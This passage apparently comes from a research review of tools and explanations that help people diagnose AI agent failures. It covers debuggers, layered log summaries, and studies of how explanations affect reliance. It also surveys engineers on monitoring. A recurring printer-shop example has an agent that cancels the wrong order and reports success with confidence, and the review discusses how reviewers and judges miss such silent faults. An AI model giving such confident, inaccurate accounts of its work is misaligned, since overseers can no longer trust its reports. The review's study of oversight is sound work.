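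Ko and Myers tested this tool with people writing a simple Pac-Man game in Alice, a programming system for animated 3D worlds. They compared five participants who had the Whyline with four from an earlier study who did not. Six debugging problems came up in both groups. Diagnosing them took 934 seconds in total without the Whyline and 120 seconds with it, a reduction by a factor of 7.8.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ko and Myers chose the six problems afterwards on the basis that they matched, and improved the tool between sessions. The first participant found the tool useful for none of three questions, while the fifth participant found it useful for all five. The number of tasks completed in 90 minutes is a better guide to the overall benefit. It rose by about 40%, from 2.25 out of six to 3.20. *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program*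 (2010) mentions a similarly modest result for Crystal, a related tool for questions about ordinary applications. Its users completed 30% more tasks and were 20% faster.

The later Java version of the Whyline was tested with a proper control group. *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2009) explains the tool with a painting program that drew lines in the wrong colour. The user drags a slider to the moment when the line appeared, clicks on the line and asks why it has that colour. The tool shows the event that created the colour and the code behind it, which uses the value of the painting program's green slider for the blue part of the colour. In an earlier study, people without the Whyline took a median of 10 minutes to find this bug.

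Twenty master's students in software engineering investigated two real bugs in ArgoUML, a 150,000-line program that none of them knew. Ten used the Whyline and ten used a conventional debugger within the same interface. They had 30 minutes per bug to find the cause and recommend a change.

| Bug | Succeeded with the Whyline | Succeeded with the debugger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A checkbox that should no longer be there | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
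| A list that left out classes with the same name | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Whyline users also finished the first task about twice as fast. Ko and Myers report that both differences in success are statistically significant under a chi-squared test. Fisher's exact test is better suited to such small groups. Under that test, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance is about 0.3% for the first task and 8.7% for the second. The evidence is therefore strong for the first task, which was easier, but leaves some doubt about the second.

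The Whyline was better at leading people to the faulty code than at explaining what was wrong with it. Those who found the cause of the second bug still needed considerable time to understand it. Ko and Myers attributed this to the tool having no information about what the program was supposed to do. Neither group could edit the program, which may have hindered the control group more, since changing the code and running it again is a common way to debug.

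The Java participants hardly ever asked why something had not happened, although this was the most common kind of question in the Alice study. The answers could take up to a minute to compute, and the wait frustrated participants. An operator facing a silent failure would often need to ask this kind of question, for example why the agent did not check the record's date.

The printer shop's operator could use the Whyline's method to trace the cancellation back to the tool call, and the tool call back to the model's reply. But the reply depends on the whole prompt, and no line of code shows which sentence in the prompt mattered. The operator would have to change the prompt and run the model again to find that out.

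### Editing a message and running it again

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a Microsoft tool that lets developers do this with teams of agents. A developer opens an earlier message, edits it and resumes from there. The tool restores a checkpoint from just before that message and starts a new branch. An overview shows the branches side by side as columns of small rectangles, one per message.

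The researchers tested the tool on two failed runs by Magentic-One. In one, the agents had to find how many at-bats a baseball player had in 1977 and gave the wrong answer after 71 messages. The other run had 90 messages.

In the first part of the study, six participants from Microsoft looked for errors in two runs, spending 15 minutes on each. They used AGDebugger for one run and a reduced version with no resets or overview for the other. They described the errors equally well with both versions. Five of the six preferred the full version, mainly because they could edit messages. With the full version, they spent about 10 of the 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit.

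In the second part, eight other participants received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. Two succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 3% to 65%, and there was no control group. Participants still rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5. Many felt that they understood the agents better after editing messages, but nobody tested whether they did.

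The participants made 24 edits, of which 14 added more specific instructions. Both successful participants edited messages near the beginning of the run. Epperson and colleagues suggest that late edits have less effect because the model still has all the earlier messages in its context. Two cases are too few to establish this, but their explanation fits the printer example, where a correction before the compaction at step 6 would also change the summary the agent reads at step 9.

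Participants were often unsure whether an edit had worked, because the agents might have behaved differently anyway. If each rerun had a 5% chance of success whatever the participant changed, two or more of 24 reruns would succeed about a third of the time. The real chance was probably lower, since the agents consistently failed these tasks, but the example shows why a single successful rerun is weak evidence that an edit worked. Epperson and colleagues recommend running the same edit several times.

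AGDebugger can return a web-browsing agent to an earlier page, but it can't undo some effects of a run, such as sending an email. Knowledge of the agents also mattered more than the interface might suggest. Some participants reasonably told the web-browsing agent to visit three sites, but this failed because the agent could carry out only one action per instruction. None of the eight participants changed the agents' configuration, apparently because they were afraid of breaking something.

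*AgentStepper* (2026) presents a similar tool for coding agents. It can pause a run before and after every model call and tool call, and the developer can then edit the prompt, the reply, the tool call or its result. Adding the tool to three existing agents required changing only 39 to 42 lines of code in each.

These tools all require someone to read the run, think of an edit and wait for the result. *DoVer* (2025) acknowledges that such small edits often work, but argues that making them by hand doesn't scale. It proposes software that chooses a minimal edit, reruns the task and measures the progress. *InconLens* (2026) notes that such debuggers help with a single run but don't show why repeated runs of the same task differ. An engineer who resumes the printer run 20 times would have 20 transcripts to compare.

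### Summaries in layers

AGDebugger did not improve people's descriptions of errors, even though reading took up most of their time. Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DiLLS*, concentrated on the reading. They first interviewed eight people who build multi-agent systems about how they had diagnosed recent failures, and found three common steps:

1. They get an overview of what the agents did. One developer of a stock-analysis system first checked that it had gathered the news, then fetched the prices, then combined the two. Only if that order was right did the individual steps make sense.
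2. They search for the behaviour that caused the failure. Related actions can be far apart in the log, and a later action may have made up for an earlier failure.
3. They interpret the failure in context. For example, they ask whether the agent should never have attempted an action, or chose the right action and carried it out badly.

The interviewees did most of this by hand. All eight found the overview mentally demanding, and some took notes to reconstruct the agents' plans. One regularly worked out for herself whether the agents had carried out their plans, because the log did not record it.

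DiLLS displays a run in three layers. The top layer is a table of the agents' plans, with the status of each action and a summary of progress. Clicking on part of an action's progress opens the second layer, which lists the operations in that action and their results. The third layer has the original log entries. A language model writes the summaries, partly by asking the agents about their plans and progress.

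Twelve developers (mostly students, average age 24) tested DiLLS on failed Magentic-One runs. Each had 20 minutes to diagnose one run with DiLLS and another 20 minutes to diagnose a different run with a plain chronological log. The study rotated four runs between the two conditions, so three people examined each run in each condition.

| Measure | Plain log | DiLLS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures reported per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
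| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Failures that all three people reported | 20% | 58% |
| Failures that only one person reported | 50% | 17% |

The differences in the first two rows were statistically significant (p < 0.05). With DiLLS, participants also reported a lower workload and were especially likely to find more bad plans and skipped actions, which are hard to see without an overview.

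Sheng and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the reports with, so it isn't clear that the participants diagnosed the runs better. Someone who listed five harmless detours would have scored higher than someone who found the one fault that mattered. The researchers did ask for evidence for each failure, which should have discouraged wild guesses. The higher agreement is encouraging, but it may have arisen because DiLLS marks actions as failed and operations as making no progress. Three people who follow the same marks will report the same things even if the marks are wrong.

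The rise in confidence is hard to interpret for the same reason. Higher confidence is useful if accuracy also rose, but otherwise an operator might stop looking too early. Some participants said the status marks helped them confirm what they already suspected, which could also happen when the suspicion is wrong.

In the printer case, a display like DiLLS could make the fault harder to find. The top layer would probably list the search and the cancellation as completed, as the agent believed. The operator would have no reason to open the search and read the date. A plain log at least shows Monday's date to anyone who reads it from the beginning.

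### Whether to show the agent's own account

DiLLS displays the agents' judgements of their own progress, and five of the 12 participants said that this helped them understand the agents' behaviour. One of them saw that the agents had found the same article as before and still failed to get the information from it, yet had judged this to be progress. She investigated and concluded that the agents were not taking their earlier attempts into account. The agents' mistaken judgement was useful because she could compare it with the record of what they had done.

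In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. The users valued information about plans and tool calls but doubted the reliability of summaries written by the agents. They preferred a display based on the agent's observable actions. Most reviewed a run only after it had finished, though some watched the intermediate steps when a task was ambiguous or risky.

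Yan and colleagues built VibeTrace on this principle. It draws the run as a graph of recorded actions and lets the user branch from an earlier step, as AGDebugger does. In their controlled study, people understood runs and diagnosed errors better with the graph than with a conventional log. VibeTrace also turns a user's corrections into written instructions for later tasks. On SWE-bench, these instructions reduced input tokens by 23.0% and cost by 15.5%, while the pass rate rose from 65.0% to 68.0%.

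Neither study isolates the effect of showing an agent's reasoning. DiLLS also differs from its plain log in layout, summaries, filters and status marks. A cleaner experiment would use the same layout for two groups, showing one group only the recorded actions and the other group the agent's reasons and its estimate of progress as well. Some runs would have to include wrong reasons, because otherwise people who trusted the agent too much would do as well as people who checked. More text also takes longer to read, so the experiment should measure response time as well as accuracy and workload.

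### From a short session to a live fault

The experimenters in these studies chose the faults partly to suit the sessions. Sheng and colleagues tried 50 questions and kept four failed runs of balanced difficulty. Epperson and colleagues picked two questions that participants could understand without special knowledge. These choices make the comparison between tools fair, but they leave out faults that take days to find or need evidence from another company's system.

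The participants' situation also differed from that of an on-call engineer. None of the Java programmers had seen ArgoUML before, whereas an on-call engineer usually knows the system and may need less help finding the right place. But the engineer has to diagnose a live fault under pressure, with interruptions and without being given a description of what went wrong. In the DiLLS study, the participants proposed solutions but did not repair anything, so their solutions remained untested.

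Experiments with small groups can detect only large effects. Suppose a new dashboard doubled the share of operators who find a fault, from 30% to 60%. An experiment would need about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. With ten in each group, as in the Java study, the experiment would usually miss it.

An experiment could get closer to real operation by mixing failed runs with successful ones and not telling participants which were which. The experimenters could then count false diagnoses as well as correct ones. Planted faults, like those in AgentErrata, would provide the correct answers that the DiLLS study lacked. With two groups of 40 people and an hour per person, such a study would take 80 hours of participants' time.

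## Experiments on how explanations affect human diagnosis

An operator can have a language model explain the failure instead of reading the log. For the lost printer order, the model might write, "The agent cancelled order A because A was the duplicate." This explanation is clear and fits the transcript, but it is wrong, because B was the duplicate by then. Explanations can have four effects on operators, and studies often measure one effect and draw conclusions about another.

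| Outcome | Meaning | How to measure it in the printer case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction | The operator finds the explanation clear and helpful | Ask for a rating |
| Understanding | The operator can predict what the agent will do | Ask which order the agent would have cancelled if the summary had named B |
| Correct diagnosis | The operator finds the fault | Check whether the operator names the outdated copy |
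| Correct reliance | The operator accepts good explanations and rejects bad ones | Give some operators a right explanation and others a wrong one, and score the groups separately |

*Who's the Leader?* (2025) studied novices debugging machine-learning code with a language model. It distinguishes over-reliance, which is following the model when it is wrong, from under-reliance, which is ignoring it when it is right. Over-reliance was more common when novices simply followed the model's suggestions, and under-reliance was more common when they directed the debugging themselves.

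Explanations can raise operators' average accuracy even when operators rely on them too much. Suppose operators working alone find the fault in 60% of failures, and a model's explanations are right 80% of the time. Operators who accept every explanation will be right 80% of the time, even though they never reject a wrong one. If the model's accuracy falls to 50% on a new kind of failure, they will do worse than they would have alone.

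Many studies of failure explanations measure only satisfaction. Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, asked six practitioners at a network technology company to judge reports on two real test failures. They did not consistently prefer reports by a team of agents to those by a single agent, which was faster and cheaper. Their judgments help in choosing between the two systems but do not show that either report helps anyone find a cause. *Explaining GitHub Actions Failures with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise asked developers how correct, clear and actionable they found explanations of failed automated builds and tests.

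### Explanations that users can correct

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, measured three of the four outcomes separately. Their program sorts messages about hockey and baseball into folders. It explains each choice by showing which words counted towards it and how many messages each folder holds.

Users can correct the program by editing its explanation. To estimate how likely a word is in a folder, the program counts how often the word occurs in that folder's messages, adds an imaginary extra count that starts at 1, and divides the result by the total of these sums for all words. If a user drags the bar for "stanley" upwards under hockey, the extra count rises and the word becomes stronger evidence for hockey.

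The 77 participants had little or no programming experience. They had 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible, starting from ten labelled messages. Forty saw the explanations and could edit them, while the other 37 could only label more messages.

| Measure | Labelling only | With editable explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness, out of 6 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Understanding, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
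| Accuracy (F1) with a limited set of words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy (F1) with every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is a perfect score. The last two rows show opposite results because people without explanations labelled far more messages, 182 on average compared with 47, and those labels helped more once the program could use every word. The third row also slightly overstates the benefit of explanations, because participants who could edit the word list ended up with about 36 words on average, while the program kept only ten for the others.

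The gain in understanding is large, but the participants with explanations also had a word list in front of them during the test. They still scored only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about the effect of folder size. The program's explanations accurately described how it worked, so the experiment could not test whether people would reject a wrong one.

### A true explanation can hide a mistake

Better understanding does not always help people notice errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with the help of a model. Some saw only the model's predicted price, while others also saw its formula, which in its simplest version added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a fixed amount. Both groups saw the same predicted price,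 so any difference between their estimates came from the presentation.

The experiments tested error detection with an apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, which made its price far too high. In the first experiment, people who saw the formula stayed closer to this price than people who did not. Yet people who saw the simple formula were best at predicting the model's prices, and they reported slightly more confidence in the model. A second experiment with lower prices reproduced the main results, but not the difference in confidence. For a less unusual apartment with two bathrooms, seeing the formula did not significantly change how far people departed from the model's price.

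In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. They tested this in the fourth experiment by warning some participants that the apartment was unusual. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the model. Participants who were warned corrected the model more, and seeing the formula made no significant difference.

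The participants were members of the public estimating prices, not engineers looking for faults. The result still suggests an easy addition to an operator's screen, a warning such as "this record is two days old", though this works only if someone has thought to check for old records.

### Causes that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a fault that people have no reason to suspect (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They trained image models to rely on a spurious cue, a feature that occurs with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it, such as a hospital's tag that appears only on X-rays of young children.

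In one experiment, 200 people judged whether a dog-breed classifier was reliable enough to use. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Participants received one of three kinds of explanation or only the model's predictions. The table gives the median rating of the faulty model, from 1 (definitely would not recommend it) to 5 (definitely would).

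| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for how much the model depends on named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Training images that most influenced the prediction | 3 | 3 |

Only warned participants who saw the concept scores rejected the faulty model. The other explanations helped somewhat, lowering its median rating from 4 to 3. But the influential training images also lowered the unwarned group's rating of a sound model from 4 to 3, so they seem to have raised general doubt more than they helped participants detect faults.

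In tests without human participants, Adebayo and colleagues also found that pixel highlighting often marked the spurious cue when the model did not rely on it. An operator could therefore blame a cue that played no part in the failure. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations can reveal unknown cues after all, but its evidence is a computed score, and people may not notice the differences that the score measures.

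### Explaining a robot's failure to a bystander

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) gave non-experts a known failure and asked for its cause and a remedy, whereas the experiments above asked people to decide how far to trust a model. In each case, a simulated robot failed to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter for one of six reasons. Seventy people first diagnosed six failures without help, then twelve more with the kind of explanation assigned to their group, except for one group that received no explanations.

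If the object was hidden, for example, the shortest explanation was only that the robot could not find it. A version with context added that the object was hidden, and one with history added that the robot had finished scanning the objects around it. The fullest explanation contained all of this.

People identified the cause better when explanations included context than when they had no explanation or one that named only the failed action. An earlier study, *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), also found that context helped people choose the right recovery. The evidence for including history is weaker. Explanations with history helped more than no explanation, but Das and colleagues do not report a significant advantage over explanations without it.

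The contextual explanations nearly stated the answer, since "hidden from view" was one of the six causes. The experiment therefore mainly shows that people need to be told the cause, not just the symptom. This is still relevant to agents, because their logs often contain only the symptom. But the scripted explanations were all correct, and a program that explains a new failure first has to find the cause.

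A second experiment, with 41 people, used explanations generated by a small neural network. These helped people identify causes about as well as the scripted ones did, but with groups of 12 to 15, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Across ten versions of the network, an average of 82% of explanations matched the correct text exactly, and the researchers used the best version. Some of its explanations were probably still wrong, but Das and colleagues do not report responses to wrong and correct explanations separately.

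### Explanations written by language models

There is little direct evidence about how wrong explanations affect the operators who read them. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) assumes that fluent but wrong explanations mislead operators, but acknowledges that this is untested in its setting. It suggests that even a study with about ten people would help. The closest experiments so far are with programmers and doctors.

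In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) gave 103 people a short faulty Python program and up to three attempts to repair it. Some saw Python's ordinary error message, and others saw a version that a small language model had rewritten as either concise advice or a longer explanation of the likely cause. People rated the concise advice as clearer and less demanding than the ordinary message, but neither rewrite significantly improved how often or how quickly they fixed the program.

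With about 35 people per group, this experiment could reliably detect a rise in the share of successful repairs from 50% to 80%. It would detect a rise from 50% to 65% only about a quarter of the time, so it may have missed a useful effect. Moraru and colleagues also cite a large randomised study in which model-written messages reduced repeated runs and further attempts.

*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) compared debugging with and without a language model and found no clear benefit. The model seemed to help somewhat with easier tasks, but it also led some programmers to spend far too long on useless approaches.

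The most informative experiment with wrong explanations comes from medicine. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received output from GPT-4, errors included, in one of three formats:

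- a diagnosis with little or no explanation;
- a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, most likely first;
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Some of this advantage may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. The benefit remained when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct, but it was not statistically significant when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

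Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct errors, but their figures for reliance don't clearly support this. When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with reasoning and 30.6% with the brief output. With the list of five, they gave GPT-4's wrong first choice 80.0% of the time. These rates come from few cases, since GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20, depending on the format. They also include radiologists who would have made the same mistake without help.

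Wrong suggestions can do harm even without an explanation. In a study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

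People can also miss out on a good diagnosis by relying too little on a model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access evidently didn't use much of its help, either because they rejected good answers or never asked for them.

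In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of assistance raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI answered correctly. On questions it answered wrongly, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and people adopted the wrong answer more often than not. The AI had low confidence on all these questions, so they are the kind a company would want a person to check.

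### What to put in an explanation

The evidence for different kinds of content is uneven.

| Content | In the printer case | Tested with people? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context of the action | The record was two days old | Yes, for robot failures, with good results |
| Recent history | The harness had just compacted the history | Yes, but its separate contribution is unclear |
| Contrast with a successful run | The successful run read a current record | Only indirectly |
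| Stated uncertainty | "I can't tell whether the record was current" | Yes, though not for agent failures |
| Link to the raw evidence | A link to the tool result at step 3 | Yes, in the form of marked images |

The closest test of whether contrast helps people diagnose failures is weak. *Time Travel* (2025) adds a language model to a standard method for finding the change that broke a program, a binary search between a version that works and a later one that doesn't. Seven developers reported that this cut their debugging time by an average of 45.6% on some kinds of bug, but these were their own estimates, and the model did more than show a contrast.

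*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cites research in which counterfactual explanations improved decisions people made with AI. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, which resembles comparing a failed run with a successful one. The same paper cites evidence that expressions of uncertainty reduce over-reliance. They help most if they appear mainly with wrong explanations. A model that writes "I'm not sure" every time would also make operators reject good explanations.

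The best support for pointing people to the raw evidence comes from a factory study. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), workers inspected products with an AI system's help, and some saw heatmaps that marked the suspected defects. Workers with heatmaps had a balanced accuracy (which gives equal weight to defective and sound products) of 96.3%, compared with 88.6% for those without. Of the workers with heatmaps, 73.1% did better than the AI alone, so they must have corrected some of its mistakes.

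But a link can reassure people who never open it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

Some designers recommend showing rival explanations as well. *OperAItor* (2026), a system for running chemical plants, has a language model list the evidence for and against each possible fault, along with checks that would distinguish between them. Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *JustDiag!*, propose a similar record for failures in computer services. They scored its output on 66 real incidents, which doesn't show whether engineers diagnose better with it. That should be tested because the radiologists often accepted wrong first choices, although their list gave reasons for each diagnosis and not the evidence against it.

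### Confidence and the cost of checking

A common objection to explanations is that they make people more confident but not more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) supports it. In three studies, people checked the work of an agent that operated a computer. With the existing display of steps and summaries, they missed small errors with large effects. A new display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

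The effect may depend on how easy an explanation is to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an automated system when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations do not consistently reduce this tendency. The factory result is consistent with this, because a worker could check a heatmap by looking at the marked spot. A radiologist who doubts a paragraph of reasoning may have to work through the whole case again.

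A simple calculation connects the objection and the reply. Let q be the chance that an explanation is wrong, L the time lost by acting on a wrong one, and c the time a check takes. If the check always reveals the error, it saves time on average when

qL > c.

If 20% of explanations are wrong (q) and acting on a wrong one loses 60 minutes (L), any check shorter than 12 minutes is worthwhile. A link to the right tool result might reduce the checking time (c) from 20 minutes to one. But if the polished explanation also convinces the operator that only 1% of explanations are wrong, the expected saving appears to be 0.6 minutes, and the one-minute check no longer seems worthwhile.

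Some checks take little effort but can't reveal the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes silently defective. When they missed the silent defects, they were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks or didn't produce evidence that would have exposed the defect, and others misread the evidence they had.

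The operator in the printer case could make the same mistake. An explanation that gives the summary as the cause might link to the line "order A is the duplicate". The operator can confirm in seconds that the line is there, but the line would be there whether or not the record was out of date. To find the fault, they have to compare the record with the shop's database.

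## Interviews and surveys of the engineers who diagnose failures

In most of the experiments on dashboards and explanations, participants knew that something had gone wrong. Engineers who talk about their own work often say they have trouble noticing failures in the first place. Interviews help uncover such problems because engineers can bring up difficulties that the researchers had not planned to test.

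Most of the evidence comes from four studies. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched data scientists use tools meant to explain a model's predictions. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues asked engineers how they keep models running. In *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues gave practitioners an invented vision model with hidden defects and asked how they would investigate it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, is the only one of the four that covers agents.

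| Study | Sample | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kaur and colleagues | Data scientists: 6 interviewed, 11 observed, 197 surveyed | Interviews, then a task with planted problems, then an online version of the task |
| Shankar and colleagues | 18 machine-learning engineers | Interviews of 45 to 75 minutes in 2021–2022 |
| Balayn and colleagues | 18 practitioners from 17 organisations | One-hour interviews about the invented model |
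| Pan and colleagues | 20 teams interviewed; 306 people surveyed, 86 of them about agents in use or on trial | Interviews of 30 to 90 minutes and a 47-question survey, April to November 2025 |

### What engineers need

The table gives the number of people who raised each need. The interviewers let the conversation vary, so when six out of 18 people raised a need, the other 12 may have agreed without mentioning it.

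| Need | Support |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer false alarms | Nine of Shankar and colleagues' 18 engineers had alerts on individual inputs and outputs, and the paper quotes four of them on the excess |
| Earlier news of whether an output was right | Six of the same 18 |
| A comparison with cases that worked | Six of the same 18 compared groups of customers or data; Balayn and colleagues quote three of their 18 on comparing individual images |
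| What changed recently | Six of Shankar and colleagues' 18 went back to an older, simpler or retrained model; one of Pan and colleagues' 20 teams kept old models running |
| The exact input | Ten of Shankar and colleagues' 18 turned live failures into test cases; one asked outright for easier access to specific examples |
| Reproducibility | Nine of the same 18 mentioned bugs from differences between the development and live systems; three mentioned forgotten random seeds |

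Some of these needs are inferences from what engineers do. For example, engineers can turn a live failure into a test case only if the system saved the input.

False alarms were the most common complaint about monitoring data. One engineer typically ignored most alerts and estimated that 90% needed no immediate action. Checks that are rarely wrong can still produce frequent false alerts when a company runs many of them. If a company monitors 100 columns of data and each check wrongly raises an alert on 1% of days, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alert on a given day is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

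Another engineer's team put two people on each shift because the alerts overwhelmed newcomers. That company was also working on a tool that tells the engineer on duty how often colleagues have ignored an alert. This could help engineers skip unimportant alerts, but if colleagues had ignored an alert that mattered, the tool would encourage the next engineer to ignore it too. None of the 18 engineers said their company had solved the problem.

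Toolmakers give much less attention to the delay in learning whether an output was right, which a better display of the transcript would not shorten. An engineer in finance told Shankar and colleagues that this information took at least two weeks to arrive and sometimes never came. The engineer called this the number one problem and could not understand why monitoring tools didn't address it. Another engineer had spent two to three years building a process for people to label live data. Pan and colleagues found the same difficulty with an insurance-approval agent, whose mistakes show up later as financial losses or delays for patients.

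Once engineers know about a failure, they often compare it with something that worked. Balayn and colleagues quote two practitioners who would compare wrongly classified images with correctly classified ones from the same classes, and a third who would compare the failures with a random sample. A random sample helps show whether a suspicious detail is common in the data as a whole. In the printer case, an operator who found an old date in the failed run would want to know how many successful runs also contained one.

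The six engineers who switched to another version of a model did so mainly to restore service, as ByteDance does when it restarts a job before diagnosing it. Returning to an earlier version also tests whether the latest change caused the failure, but only if the company kept that version. With agents, the change may come from outside the company. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed ran older models alongside new ones because upgrades could break its agent's workflow.

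Engineers also lose time when they can't tell what the system received. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study spent a day and a half debugging a result before discovering that somebody had run the program with the wrong inputs. Another could debug quickly by downloading a live run and running it on their own machine. These engineers mostly worked with tables, images and documents. For an agent, the equivalent input is the full prompt for each call.

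### How companies check agents in use

The survey by Pan and colleagues suggests that companies rely heavily on people to notice an agent's failures. Of the 31 respondents with agents in use or on trial who answered the question, 74% had people check the agent's output, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules (respondents could choose several methods). The respondents weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure would run from about 57% to 86% because there were only 31 answers.

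Every interviewed team that used a judge also used human reviewers. The judge scores its confidence in each response, experts review those with low scores, and the team checks a random share of the rest. A judge might well have given the printer agent's confident report a high score. If the shop then checked a random 5% of high-scoring reports, it would have had a one-in-twenty chance of reviewing that report.

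Companies also limit what their agents do, which makes failures less likely to cause damage and probably easier to diagnose. Of the surveyed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and six of the 20 interviewed teams allowed their agents only to read data. An engineer can read a ten-step transcript in full, whereas many of the tools in the earlier experiments were designed for much longer runs. These limits date from 2025, and companies may have relaxed them as models improved.

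Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark for their agent and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. Live failures are an important guide to what these teams test next, so a wrong diagnosis can also lead to the wrong test.

In this survey, only one of 29 respondents (3%) ranked "Transparency and Governance" as their biggest challenge, while 38% chose "Core Technical Performance". This is poor evidence that engineers don't want help with diagnosis, because the survey offered only five broad categories. "Transparency and Governance" grouped explainability with fairness and legal responsibility, while reproducibility came under data and model integrity. Someone who spends all week trying to find out why an agent is unreliable could reasonably have chosen technical performance.

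### What people say and what they do

Kaur and colleagues compared people's confidence with their performance. They first asked six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built a task around the answers. Eleven other data scientists at a large technology company received a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, with charts of how much each input contributed to the predictions. Six used charts from a model designed to be easy to interpret, and five used SHAP, a popular tool that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

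The researchers counted a problem as found if the participant expressed any confusion or suspicion about it, or said that it needed more testing.

| Problem | Found by, out of 11 |
| --- | --- |
| The data came from 1994 and might not suit the present | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Some high earners' ages had been replaced with the average, 38 | 4 |
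| Two columns both recorded education | 3 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |

Participants found about two and a half of the six problems on average, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The top row overstates how observant they were, because the researchers asked directly whether the model would work on current data. For the last four problems, the researchers asked only how the input related to income, and participants found the problem in 11 of 44 opportunities (25%). One participant saw the spike at age 38 and admitted not knowing the reason for it, but still concluded that it "makes sense".

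For the survey, Kaur and colleagues showed some of the 197 participants scrambled charts that presented the least important inputs as the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they did not rate the explanations as significantly less reasonable and were not significantly less willing to put the model into use. Across all groups, about two-thirds of participants rated the model's readiness highly. Depending on the chart, between 2% and 6% of participants could accurately describe what the score axis meant.

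People who were more confident that they understood the charts did tend to read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. People with more machine learning experience read the charts better and were more cautious about using the model. A company could therefore learn something from an engineer's confidence, but a high confidence rating would not prove that the engineer would notice a fault.

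Asking practitioners only for their favourite display might also lead designers to leave out others that they would use. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes a study in which ten practitioners used an explanation tool with several kinds of display. The researchers wanted to know which kind people preferred, but participants often used all of them and asked to switch between them.

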